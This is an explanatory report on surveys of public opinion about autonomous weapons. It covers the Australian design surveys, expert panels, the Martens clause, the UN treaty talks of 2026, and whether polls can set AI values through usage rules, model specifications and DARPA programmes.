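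Participants who chose human control mostly worried about mistakes. One wanted to be sure that the target "isn't a party boat or something". Several wrote that a person must be involved when a machine carries bombs over places where people live, but that a submarine could manage on its own. Yet 68% of participants added some human control to the submarine and only 28% to the drone. This may be because the submarine's slider let them add a little control, while the drone's feature was all or nothing and competed with six others. Only 7% wanted human approval for every mine in the submarine task, which is below the drone's 28% and fits what people wrote. The researchers warn that the tasks differed in too many ways for a direct comparison.

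People's choices in the two tasks were also only loosely related. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% bought human-assisted decisions for the drone. The totals imply that about 30% of everyone else did. If people valued human control equally for every weapon, the gap should be larger. Some people may have judged each weapon on its own risks, and others may have clicked without much thought.

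The written reasons show that people often bought a feature for a purpose its inventors had not intended. The researchers offered video recordings to promote accountability. Some participants wanted evidence of war crimes, but many wanted to settle disputes about what the drone had hit, or to improve its performance. Several bought the emergency communication system because phone coverage is poor in remote Australia and fails during bushfires. They seem to have been thinking more about their own safety in a disaster than about the drone, so the 39% for this feature is weak evidence of how people want a weapon to behave.

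### What the opponents bought

Before the design tasks, the researchers asked participants what they thought of "autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target" for Australia's defence. 54% supported developing them and 13% did not know. 25% were opposed unless the technologies were better than humans at detecting and striking targets, and 8% were opposed even if they were better. The objection therefore depended on performance for about three quarters of the 33% who were opposed.

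These results are far more favourable than those of the Ipsos poll of late 2018, in which most Australians were opposed. About 40% of all Australians in that poll agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, five times the 8% who remained opposed here. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the Australian researchers asked about development, not use, and a "target" can be a missile rather than a person. Some people who agree that machines should never kill may also assume that the machines would do it badly.

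The drone task shows what the opponents then bought. The researchers found three groups of participants with similar designs.

| Main purchases | Share of participants | Opposed beforehand | Bought human-assisted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries and video | 58% | 30% | 0% |
| Emergency communications | 23% | 36% | 42% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 19% | 42% | 99% |

Multiplying each group's size by its share of opponents shows that the 33% who were opposed were made up of 17 percentage points from the first group and 8 from each of the other two. If opponents bought the same things as other members of their group, human-assisted decisions were bought by none of the opponents in the first group, about 3.5 of the 8 points in the second, and nearly all of those in the third. Roughly a third of opponents would therefore have bought human control for the drone. The same calculation for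 supporters gives a quarter.

Even in the group that almost always bought human control, supporters of autonomous weapons slightly outnumbered opponents, 46% to 42%. In the submarine task, only about one in eight opponents belonged to the group that put human control first, while about two thirds belonged to the large group that increased every feature a little.

The researchers take the variety of designs as evidence that public opinion is more nuanced than answers to a yes-or-no question suggest. This seems right for opponents who would accept a weapon that outperformed humans. These opponents had just read that the drone hit its intended target 98% of the time. Many may have thought this met their condition, in which case spending money on batteries was consistent with their view.

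The designs reveal much less about the 8% who reject these weapons however well they work. As in Rosendorf and colleagues' forced choice between two drones, picking an option did not mean accepting the weapon. The published results also combine this group with the conditional opponents, so they do not show whether the 8% designed different weapons from everyone else.

### What the organisers decide in advance

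A budget solves a problem with rating scales, which don't make people choose between features. The Dutch defence staff and American civilians who rated a drone strike from 0 to 100 could express strong concern about everything. If citizens rate safety, accountability and human control at 90 each, an engineer learns very little about what to build. Someone who gives up human control to pay for better sensors has at least shown which of the two she would sacrifice at those prices.

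But the researchers and their experts set the prices. A feature that 40% of people buy may be what they wanted most or what they could afford with the money they had left. The researchers conclude that the public considers other values at least as important as human control. The written reasons give this some support, since many people clearly cared about whether the weapon would work, but the share of people who bought each feature cannot establish it alone, because it depends on the prices.

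The default accuracy may have mattered as much as the prices. Rosendorf and colleagues found that people who get no figures tend to expect many mistakes from an autonomous drone. The Australians read that their drone hit the intended target in 98% of cases, which removed much of the usual reason for wanting a human to check. The figure is also ambiguous, because a drone can hit what it aimed at 98% of the time and still aim at the wrong people.

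Participants also had no way to refuse the weapon, so a protester who left every slider alone would have appeared in the results as wanting a fully autonomous submarine. The 9% of participants who changed hardly anything make up more than a quarter of the 31% who added no human control, so some of the apparent preference for full autonomy is just inaction. Most of that 9% were probably not protesters, because opponents were no more common among them than in the whole sample, whereas people with no opinion were more common.

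Citizens who advise on lifting a lockdown do not need the option to refuse, because the government has to decide something, but a government can choose not to build a bomber. Boshuijzen-van Burken openly assumes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in themselves if a state uses them lawfully and for justice. She adds that ethicists and designers should first discuss why anyone would want such weapons. That discussion could end with a decision not to build one, but the survey started at the design stage.

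The researchers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. They asked about support beforehand to detect any general dislike of the weapons. Participants could click on each feature to read its advantages and disadvantages, and few complained in their comments about how the researchers turned values into features. One participant suspected the opposite bias and accused the researchers of trying to prove that people don't want autonomous drones.

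To measure the effect of the menu directly, a follow-up study could randomly vary the price of human control and the drone's accuracy, and let half the participants return the money and build nothing. If demand for human control hardly changed, the original result would be much more convincing. The Australian team instead recommends repeating the survey in allied countries and using the same format for different weapons, which would answer other questions.

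### Two panels and six options

Discussion lets participants challenge the options they are given. For *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) invited 33 experts to online panels, and 14 took part, in two groups. Twelve gave usable answers: four researchers, three people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

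In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road, and detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts read six options, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each, and ranked them from most to least acceptable. When they met online, they chose from a list the values that each option promoted or threatened. Then they discussed those values, ranked the options again and talked about whether they had changed their minds.

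| What the drone does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Recognises the people as enemies with 99% confidence and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Recognises the people as enemies with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
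| None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen and Dignum emphasise that the two automatic attacks swapped places. Most participants said that they had not changed their ranking or not meant to, so the discussion may have influenced them without their noticing. This is weak evidence because, with 12 people, one or two changes of mind can reverse a close result, and people who rank six options twice may give slightly different answers even without a discussion in between. A comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion would have helped.

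The more informative result is that, both times, the panels preferred every option that left the attack to a person over both options that did not. "None of these options is acceptable" came last, but this does not mean that the experts accepted autonomous weapons, because the first option was only a warning, which even a committed campaigner against such weapons could accept.

The order of the options may also have affected the ranking. The questionnaire in the paper's appendix lists them in exactly the order of the final ranking. The appendix may just show a completed copy, but if participants saw the options in this order, some may have left the list largely as it was.

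In the discussion, a computer vision expert considered 99% confidence too uncertain to rely on, while military participants thought it made the drone more reliable. The Australians, who read that their submarine had 99% confidence and their drone 98% accuracy, probably disagreed in the same way about what these figures meant, but a survey doesn't let respondents discover such disagreements.

The experts had a list of 16 values, including fairness and explainability. Those they most often considered relevant included safety, meaningful human control, proportionality and accountability, but not human dignity. When the researchers asked what was missing, the experts named three principles of the laws of war: distinction (telling fighters from civilians), necessity and precaution. They also named accuracy, human autonomy, security, usability, human skills, the relationship between people and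 robots, and the mental health of the troops. The list was meant for decisions about killing but left out distinction, and a survey in which people could only tick boxes might never have revealed that omission.

Verdiesen and Dignum admit that they weakened this advantage by writing the options themselves, because participants help to write them in the original version of the method. They also doubt that such a discussion can help supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons understand each other, although they found that participants learned more about each other's views. They defend the small sample by arguing that the participants knew the subject well, but think that people without that knowledge might rank the options differently.

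### Whether a feature does its job

People can choose a design feature for a good reason and still be wrong about what it does. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of software that labels objects on a screen as, for example, a person or a vehicle. Armies hope these labels will help soldiers avoid mistakes, while critics fear that soldiers will trust the labels too much. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios, with or without the labels.

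The labels made no significant difference. But the scenarios were fairly simple, and people who can already identify what they see have little use for a label. Soldiers would need the software most in smoke or at night, when wrong labels would also be hardest to notice.

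## Whether survey results can guide the law on autonomous weapons

The Martens clause gives campaigners a legal reason to cite polls about autonomous weapons, because it appeals to public conscience where no specific rule applies. Campaigners can also cite polls on democratic grounds, because armed forces act in their citizens' name and citizens should therefore have a say in how those forces fight.

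### A compromise from 1899

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree about military occupation. According to a 2018 Human Rights Watch report, the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, while weaker countries thought the proposed rules protected civilians too little. Under the clause, which was meant for the preamble, people in situations the treaty left out would still be protected by international law until states had a more complete code. That protection would result from the customs of "civilized nations", the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". Someone who resisted an occupier could then claim some protection even if no article covered him.

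The modern version of the clause is in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects civilians and combatants under principles drawn from "established custom", the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The drafters dropped the reference to civilised nations and put the clause in the main text. Most weapons treaties since 1925 also include it, usually in the preamble, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. A preamble does not bind states, but lawyers can use it to interpret the articles that do.

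The clause matters only where no specific law applies. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Russia contended that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If Russia is right, the clause has little to add. Human Rights Watch replies that existing law covers these weapons only in general terms. A commander must distinguish civilians from fighters whatever the weapon, but no treaty specifies whether a machine may choose the target. This reply seems right, because the same general rules applied to blinding lasers, and states still saw a need to ban those specifically.

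### Three readings of the clause

Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has, and so about what a poll could do.

| Reading | What follows if the public rejects a weapon |
|---|---|
| A reminder that custom still applies when treaties are silent | Nothing directly, because custom depends on what states do and accept as law |
| An aid to interpreting other rules | Courts and governments should resolve unclear rules in line with the public's view |
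| A rule in its own right | The weapon is unlawful, even if it breaks no other rule |

Human Rights Watch objects that the first reading makes most of the clause redundant. Lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has a purpose, and if custom were all that mattered, the drafters would not have needed to mention humanity or conscience.

On the second reading, which comes from the jurist Antonio Cassese, public opinion can help a court interpret an unclear rule. Suppose a commander released a weapon without knowing what it would hit, and a court has to decide whether he took enough precautions to spare civilians. If the rule on precautions is unclear, strong public insistence on human control would be a reason to decide against him.

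Under the third reading, a poll could make a weapon illegal without any written rule, and the next poll could make it legal again. Few governments would accept that. Human Rights Watch itself relies on a weaker claim, that states must at least consider humanity and conscience when they examine a new weapon. This claim is enough to support a call for a new treaty, since states can agree to a treaty for any reason, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

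### From conscience to a ban

Human Rights Watch's argument has four steps:

1. The Martens clause gives public conscience weight in judging new weapons.
2. The opinions of the public and of governments reveal what public conscience demands.
3. Those opinions are firmly against autonomous weapons.
4. States should therefore prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons.

The first step of the argument holds under the second and third readings of the clause. The weaker claim about what states must consider would also be enough.

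The second step is more doubtful, because an opinion about a weapon may come from patriotism, worry about cost or a film. Human Rights Watch defines the dictates of public conscience as moral guidelines based on a knowledge of right and wrong. Like Horowitz, the philosopher Peter Asaro distinguishes public conscience from public opinion. He has argued that a society works out its conscience through public discussion, scholarship, art and collective action, so nobody should reduce it to survey results. This is plausible, but it makes conscience hard to measure, and supporters of autonomous weapons could also cite scholars and films to claim that conscience is on their side.

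Human Rights Watch also relies on open letters from experts, which it thinks reflect conscience "even better than surveys do" because experts have considered the issue in more depth. However, only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so it can't show how many experts disagree. The 2019 survey of AI researchers is therefore better evidence of expert opinion, even though few of the researchers contacted took part.

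Surveys come closer to measuring conscience when they ask for reasons. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, about 40% of all respondents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is clearly a moral objection. The share with any moral objection could be higher, because others may have objected on moral grounds to the deaths of civilians.

The third step has a gap, because Ipsos asked about using autonomous weapons in war, while Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit developing them as well. People are often more favourable to development than to use. A campaigner can argue that it is hard to keep an army from using a weapon it already owns, but that is a practical argument that polls on use do not settle.

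### How stable an opinion has to be

There is no agreed threshold for how widespread or firm public opposition must be to guide the law. Dean (2022) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* that more data cannot settle this, because how much public revulsion is enough is itself a moral question.

Requiring opposition to autonomous weapons to hold under every possible question wording would be too strict. Many people who reject torture would probably hesitate if a pollster described a hidden bomb and a prisoner who knew where it was, but this would not mean that torture is consistent with the public conscience. Accepting the result of any single wording would be worse, because whoever wrote the question could then decide the law.

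A reasonable standard is that most people should still object after hearing accurate information and the main arguments on both sides, and should still object some years later. Opposition to autonomous weapons meets the easiest part of this standard, because calling them "lethal robots" made little difference. It held up less well when Gallup mentioned that other countries might develop the weapons first, or when Rosendorf and colleagues described the autonomous drone as safer for civilians. The demand for human approval looks firmer, but the questions about it mentioned no drawbacks. The Ipsos polls gave respondents neither side's arguments.

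People who would accept a more accurate weapon may still have good reason to want a ban. Suppose a woman would accept an autonomous drone that kills fewer civilians than a human pilot does. In an experiment, she hears about its accuracy from researchers who have no obvious reason to mislead her, but in a war she would have to rely on an army that tests its weapons in secret and wants to use them. She might prefer a complete ban to a rule that allows only accurate weapons, because outsiders could not check whether the army was following the rule. The experiments on accuracy are therefore weaker evidence against a treaty than they first appear. If independent testing became possible, though, she would probably want states to review the ban, unlike someone who thinks machines should never decide to kill.

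### Which public

The clause does not define the "public". When Carpenter published her American results in openDemocracy, she acknowledged that the diplomats who drafted the clause probably meant world opinion. She added that American officials still had to take American opinion into account.

Even with surveys from every country, someone would have to decide how to combine them. The 2018 Ipsos poll found 61% opposition using a simple average of countries. Weighting them by population would cut that to a little over half, leaving campaigners with a much slimmer majority. States are legally equal, which favours the simple average. However, conscience belongs to people, so weighting by population seems better for measuring it.

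The people autonomous weapons might kill arguably have the strongest claim to be heard, but pollsters have rarely asked them. This is a particular problem for arguments that the weapons disrespect their victims.

### Robots, corpses and copper bullets

Asaro argued in 2012 that killing by machine violates human dignity because a machine can't recognise its target's humanity. The standard reply, which Dean attributes to the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, is that cruise missiles and artillery shells can't recognise it either.

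In 2016 Sparrow proposed a way around this dispute. As Dean explains, Sparrow argues that social convention partly determines what counts as respect. Burning a corpse, for example, is disrespectful in a society that sees it as an insult, but not in one that sees it as an honour. Sparrow believes most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life. If so, using one is disrespectful even if philosophers can find no deeper reason. On this view, public opinion is both evidence that the weapons are wrong and part of what makes them wrong.

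The evidence for widespread revulsion is too weak to support this argument. Sparrow relied mainly on Carpenter's survey, and Dean notes that its respondents could have opposed the weapons for reasons other than revulsion, such as pacifism or doubts about accuracy. Dean wrongly says the survey did not ask for reasons, but the reasons people gave largely support his doubt. The most common was that machines have poor judgement, which may be a concern about mistakes rather than an expression of revulsion.

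Jenkins and Purves accept that public aversion counts against a technology, but only if the aversion has a sound moral basis. One of Dean's examples supports this view. A nation at war begs its enemy to send only white soldiers, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. The enemy has no reason to comply. But in another of Dean's examples, a nation believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its enemy not to use bullets that contain it. If other bullets worked equally well, the enemy would have some reason to use them, even if the belief were superstition.

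Dean concludes that conventions about respect provide a real but fairly weak reason for action. A rule against touching strangers with the left hand gives way when someone has to pull a woman out of a burning car. He thinks respect for common attitudes could similarly give way if autonomous weapons saved lives.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that the strength and popularity of the feeling are enough to justify seeking a ban. It also means that much depends on whether the weapons would save lives, since even a weak reason for a ban can be enough if there is no reason against one. In the copper example, the people who object are the ones who would be shot, but American revulsion is poor evidence of whether Nigerian villagers would find a robot's attack more disrespectful than a pilot's.

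Sparrow concedes that revulsion may fade as people get used to the weapons, which would weaken his reason for a ban. A government could then overcome the objection by ignoring it for long enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base lasting law on convention.

### Limits short of a ban

Dean argues that states can respect common attitudes without banning all autonomous weapons. They could, for example, prohibit those that target people but allow those that shoot down missiles, or require a supervisor who can stop an attack.

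Such limits fit the survey results better than a ban on all autonomous weapons would. Respondents were fairly tolerant of the autonomous defence system in Jungherr and colleagues' study and of the Australian mine-clearing submarine. Most people seem to object to machines that kill people, and a treaty that also banned a ship's missile defences would go well beyond that objection.

Human Rights Watch answers that regulation would be too weak. It argues that if states only limited where armies could use the weapons, forces with little regard for human life could still get them, and the weapons would still violate the dignity of the soldiers they killed. The first argument has some merit, because a complete ban would probably make the weapons rarer, though the least scrupulous forces might ignore a ban too. The argument about dignity is a good objection to limits on location, but a rule against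 targeting people would largely address it.

The choice between regulation and a ban is also partly a matter of wording. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, argues on behalf of Human Rights Watch that requiring meaningful human control amounts to prohibiting weapons that lack it. But governments would still have to define such control. Many autonomous weapons would remain legal if a commander only had to choose the time and area of an attack, while requiring a person to approve each attack would prohibit them all.

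### The democratic argument

Citizens pay for their armed forces, may have to serve in them, and may suffer retaliation for what those forces do, so it seems they should have some say over which weapons are used. This argument does not depend on a theory of conscience, so a man who supports autonomous weapons because they might save his brother in the army has as much right to a say as someone who opposes them out of concern for dignity.

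For the same reason, the argument can favour either side. In India in 2018, for example, it would have favoured the weapons. A campaigner who appeals to democracy when the polls favour a ban has to accept that the same appeal can count against one. People normally have a say by voting for representatives who debate and decide. Those representatives can learn from a poll what people think, but they still have to make the decision.

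One objection to letting surveys guide the law is that citizens know too little and should defer to soldiers. An opponent of the campaign for a ban told Carpenter, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." But citizens need not understand guidance software to decide that someone must answer for every strike. They can set such aims and leave the technical rules to officials, as they do with nuclear power or medicines. Deferring to soldiers also might not favour the weapons, since soldiers seem at least as wary of them as civilians are.

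Political leaders also shape the opinions that are supposed to guide them. Most Republicans sided with Hegseth against Anthropic, for example, although most had also wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. Campaigners try to influence opinion too, and Human Rights Watch advised governments to speak out against the weapons "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". If such efforts succeed, polls will be weaker evidence of what people would have thought by themselves. That does not make the new opinions illegitimate, because opponents of slavery also had to change the public conscience. It matters more whether people heard the other side before they made up their minds.

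The hardest problem for the democratic argument is that it gives no say to the people the weapons would be used against. A majority might approve of a weapon because their army would use it only abroad. The laws of war exist largely to protect people who have no vote in the country attacking them, and Martens wrote his clause during a dispute about foreign occupation. A domestic majority is therefore a better reason for a government to restrain its own forces than to weaken the protection of foreigners. Even restraint could harm foreigners, though, if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians.

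### Polls and the UN talks

Campaigners have presented public opinion to diplomats as evidence about the Martens clause. In August 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that governments' statements showed that the public conscience favours human control, and that experts and the general public had reached similar conclusions. Governments have also cited the clause and moral concerns in the talks. By July 2018, 26 governments supported a ban.

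Governments' positions do not simply follow their citizens' opinions. Most Russians and Americans opposed using autonomous weapons in the campaign's last Ipsos poll, but their governments have led the resistance to a treaty. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged at the UN in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

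The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others want. From 2024 to 2026, the expert group met formally for 30 days to discuss possible elements of an agreement, according to a United Nations transcript. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In September, 128 states agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), although Løvold describes it as heavily watered down.

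The review conference opened on 16 November, and a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates to work towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Løvold describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the other phrase.

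The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop "an instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Decisions require consensus, so even a much larger number would not be enough if any state objected.

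Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could set stronger rules, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably not join. Hiebert reports that at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed even a non-binding declaration, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel all refused.

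Polls might matter more to a separate treaty, because each government could decide whether to join and voters could press it to do so. YouGov's 2019 poll in ten European countries found a large majority for a ban on autonomous weapons. But that was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and several European countries have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A new poll in the same countries, with a question that mentions this threat, would better show whether their citizens still want a ban.

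## Whether survey results can set the values of AI systems

Companies and military contractors could also act on polls about autonomous weapons. They have to decide which values, rules and trade-offs an AI system should follow, a task known as value specification, and some have asked the public or professionals for help. Engineers who use a poll this way have to turn it into something a machine can follow without a person there to interpret it, whereas a lawmaker who reads the same poll can still judge each new case.

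### Four places to put an opinion

A developer might read that about three quarters of Americans want a person to approve any use of lethal force. She could use that opinion in any of four places, but each requires a different kind of answer from the public.

| Where the opinion goes | Example | What a survey would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition in the developer's usage rules | "Customers may not use this model to attack people without human approval" | Should the company allow this use, and are there exceptions? |
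| A principle in a document about the model's behaviour | "Leave decisions about killing to people" | Which principle comes first in a conflict, and who may override it? |
| A numerical threshold in a weapon's software | "Attack only if at least 99% sure" | How bad is one kind of mistake compared with another? |
| Training data or a test standard | Thousands of judgements about particular strikes | What should happen in each case, and why? |

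A usage rule is the easiest kind of standard to base on a poll. It binds the customer, so the model does not have to interpret it. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was one such rule. Yes-or-no answers from respondents are nearly enough to set a usage rule, provided the pollster asks about one use at a time. But the rule does not give the model any values, so a customer who secretly breaks it will get the same help as before unless the developer has also trained the model to refuse.

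Principles can conflict, so people have to rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can override many of the defaults but not the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions. A respondent who wants human approval for lethal force would also have to say whether a defence ministry could override that requirement. The document's red lines rule out using the models for "acts of violence", such as war crimes and genocide, or for creating cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. They do not mention autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether a lawful strike in a war would count as an act of violence.

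To set a probability threshold for attacking, people have to compare harms. Suppose a weapon's software estimates the probability p that a person is a fighter, and that killing a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as letting a fighter escape. The expected harm of attacking is then (1 − p) × k, and the expected harm of holding fire is p. Attacking does less harm only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). If k is 9, the threshold is 90%, and if k is 99, it is 99%. A designer who picks 99% because it sounds safe is in effect treating the mistaken killing of a civilian as 99 times as bad as letting a fighter escape.

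Few surveys ask for anything like k. Someone who thinks machines should never decide to kill could not give a number even if asked, because her objection is not about mistakes. She would accept only a setting at which the weapon never attacks. The threshold also means little unless the software's estimates are reliable, so that those made with 99% confidence are right 99 times out of 100.

Developers who use training data do not have to write a rule. They give the system many judgements about particular cases and let it find the pattern, or they hold some cases back to test it. A one-line poll is useless for this because respondents would have to judge hundreds of situations, such as a fighter carrying a wounded comrade or a child holding a rifle. Even then, the system might go wrong in situations that nobody thought to include.

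### Three rules from one experiment

When Rosendorf and colleagues told Americans nothing about the risk to civilians, 7% chose an autonomous drone over a remote-controlled one. Among those who read that the autonomous drone was modestly safer, 62% chose it. A designer who wanted to respect these answers could draw at least three rules from them:

- **Never:** the weapon may not attack without a person's approval.
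- **Only if more accurate:** it may attack by itself once tests have proved that it makes fewer mistakes than a human operator.
- **Follow the majority:** it may do whatever most people currently accept.

The "never" rule assumes that the 93% who rejected the autonomous drone would reject it however well it worked. That is probably false for many of them, since only 38% of the people who read about a modestly safer drone still rejected it. If the assumption is wrong, civilians may die whom the better weapon would have spared. But the rule's big practical advantage is that nobody has to measure accuracy to apply it, so an army cannot get around it by exaggerating its test results.

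The accuracy rule fits the experiment best, because it treats the objection as depending on accuracy. However, the designer would have to prove that the drone is as accurate as respondents were told, and choose whether to compare it with an average pilot or the best one. A drone that did well in tests over desert roads might do badly in a crowded town, or against an enemy who had learned to fool it.

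A drone that is more accurate per strike can also kill more civilians overall. If an autonomous drone makes half as many mistakes per strike but is so cheap that the army carries out three times as many strikes, it will kill one and a half times as many civilians. The experiment described a single mission, so respondents had no reason to think about this. They also had to pick one of the two drones, and the rule would turn that reluctant choice into a general permission.

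Following the majority works worst, although it sounds the most democratic. In the experiment, similar people surveyed in the same month formed opposite majorities depending only on what they had read. Whoever decided what respondents read before answering would therefore control the weapon in practice. A defender of this rule could rightly reply that laws also change with public opinion, and that a fixed rule would preserve the attitudes of 2022 for ever. But a parliament changes a law by debating and passing a text, and soldiers can learn about the change before they act on it.

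None of these rules follows from the data, because respondents chose a drone for one mission rather than a rule for all missions. Someone who picked the safer autonomous drone might still want the "never" rule if they distrusted the army's tests. A better survey would ask people about the rules themselves and tell them the main drawback of each.

### Driverless cars and chatbots

The best-known attempt to collect moral judgements for machines was the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed visitors a driverless car about to kill someone and asked whom the car should spare. By 2018 it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker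 in one cluster of mostly Asian countries.

This sample was huge but not representative, because it consisted of people who came across the website and wanted to play. Visitors also had no way to say that the car should ignore age. The results would apply poorly to weapons, because a weapon can almost always hold fire, whereas in the car's dilemma somebody dies whatever the car does and nobody wanted to kill anyone.

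Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and things the model could not do, which left 275 statements.

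The team chose among these by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the probability that a member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the probability for the other group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723.

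Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which might be tolerable in a chatbot but not in a weapon.

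One of the public's principles came close to addressing lethal force. It borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and required the model to prefer the response least likely to injure a human "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The first half seems to forbid helping with any attack, but the second could favour using the autonomous drone if a less accurate weapon would otherwise kill more villagers. People who voted for this principle were thinking about a chatbot, so their votes cannot settle which half should take priority.

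OpenAI asked a broader group of people but gave them less control over the subject. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the company reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to prompts it had selected. A separate AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the agreement may be partly due to that training rather than to the Model Spec.

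Most of the disagreements were about political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Staff turned some of them into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and deferred or rejected others. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. A rule on lethal force would presumably rank near the top, so the public would have the least influence on it.

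OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026. The document now centres on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI is asking the public where people disagree with the new balance and admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

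### Medics, then weapons

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has studied the values of military professionals instead. Its In the Moment programme began with medics who must decide which casualty to treat first. According to Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*, such decisions have no right answers for developers to train a system on. The programme therefore tries to make an AI system decide as a particular expert would.

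In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes on which medics differ: how much they consider patients' blame for the situation, favour their own unit, protect their own safety, and search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have. The researchers measured these attributes in 64 military medical staff, then showed them decisions by AI systems whose choices resembled their own to different degrees.

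The medics trusted a system more when it decided as they did, but the correlation was weak (0.22 to 0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the differences in trust. But when they had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose the one that matched their attributes over an ordinary one 85% of the time.

Neither subject given for the second phase of DARPA's program involves deciding to kill. DARPA (2022) had planned to move on to mass-casualty events, but *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, says the phase is about cybersecurity instead.

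DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV, aims to create tests of how ethically autonomous weapons would behave in simulated attacks. It does not build weapons. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks contractors to break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things they can measure. They must also draw on the laws of war, military doctrine and rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force. A contractor could then grade a weapon on each principle. DARPA also wants to know whether slight changes to a scenario alter the grade, since a test whose results vary with such small changes would be useless.

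In DARPA's 2024 announcement of seven contracts, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

| Project | Whose judgements | About what | Any question about lethal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website | Whom a car should spare in an accident | No |
| Collective constitution | 1,002 American adults | Rules for a chatbot | None reported |
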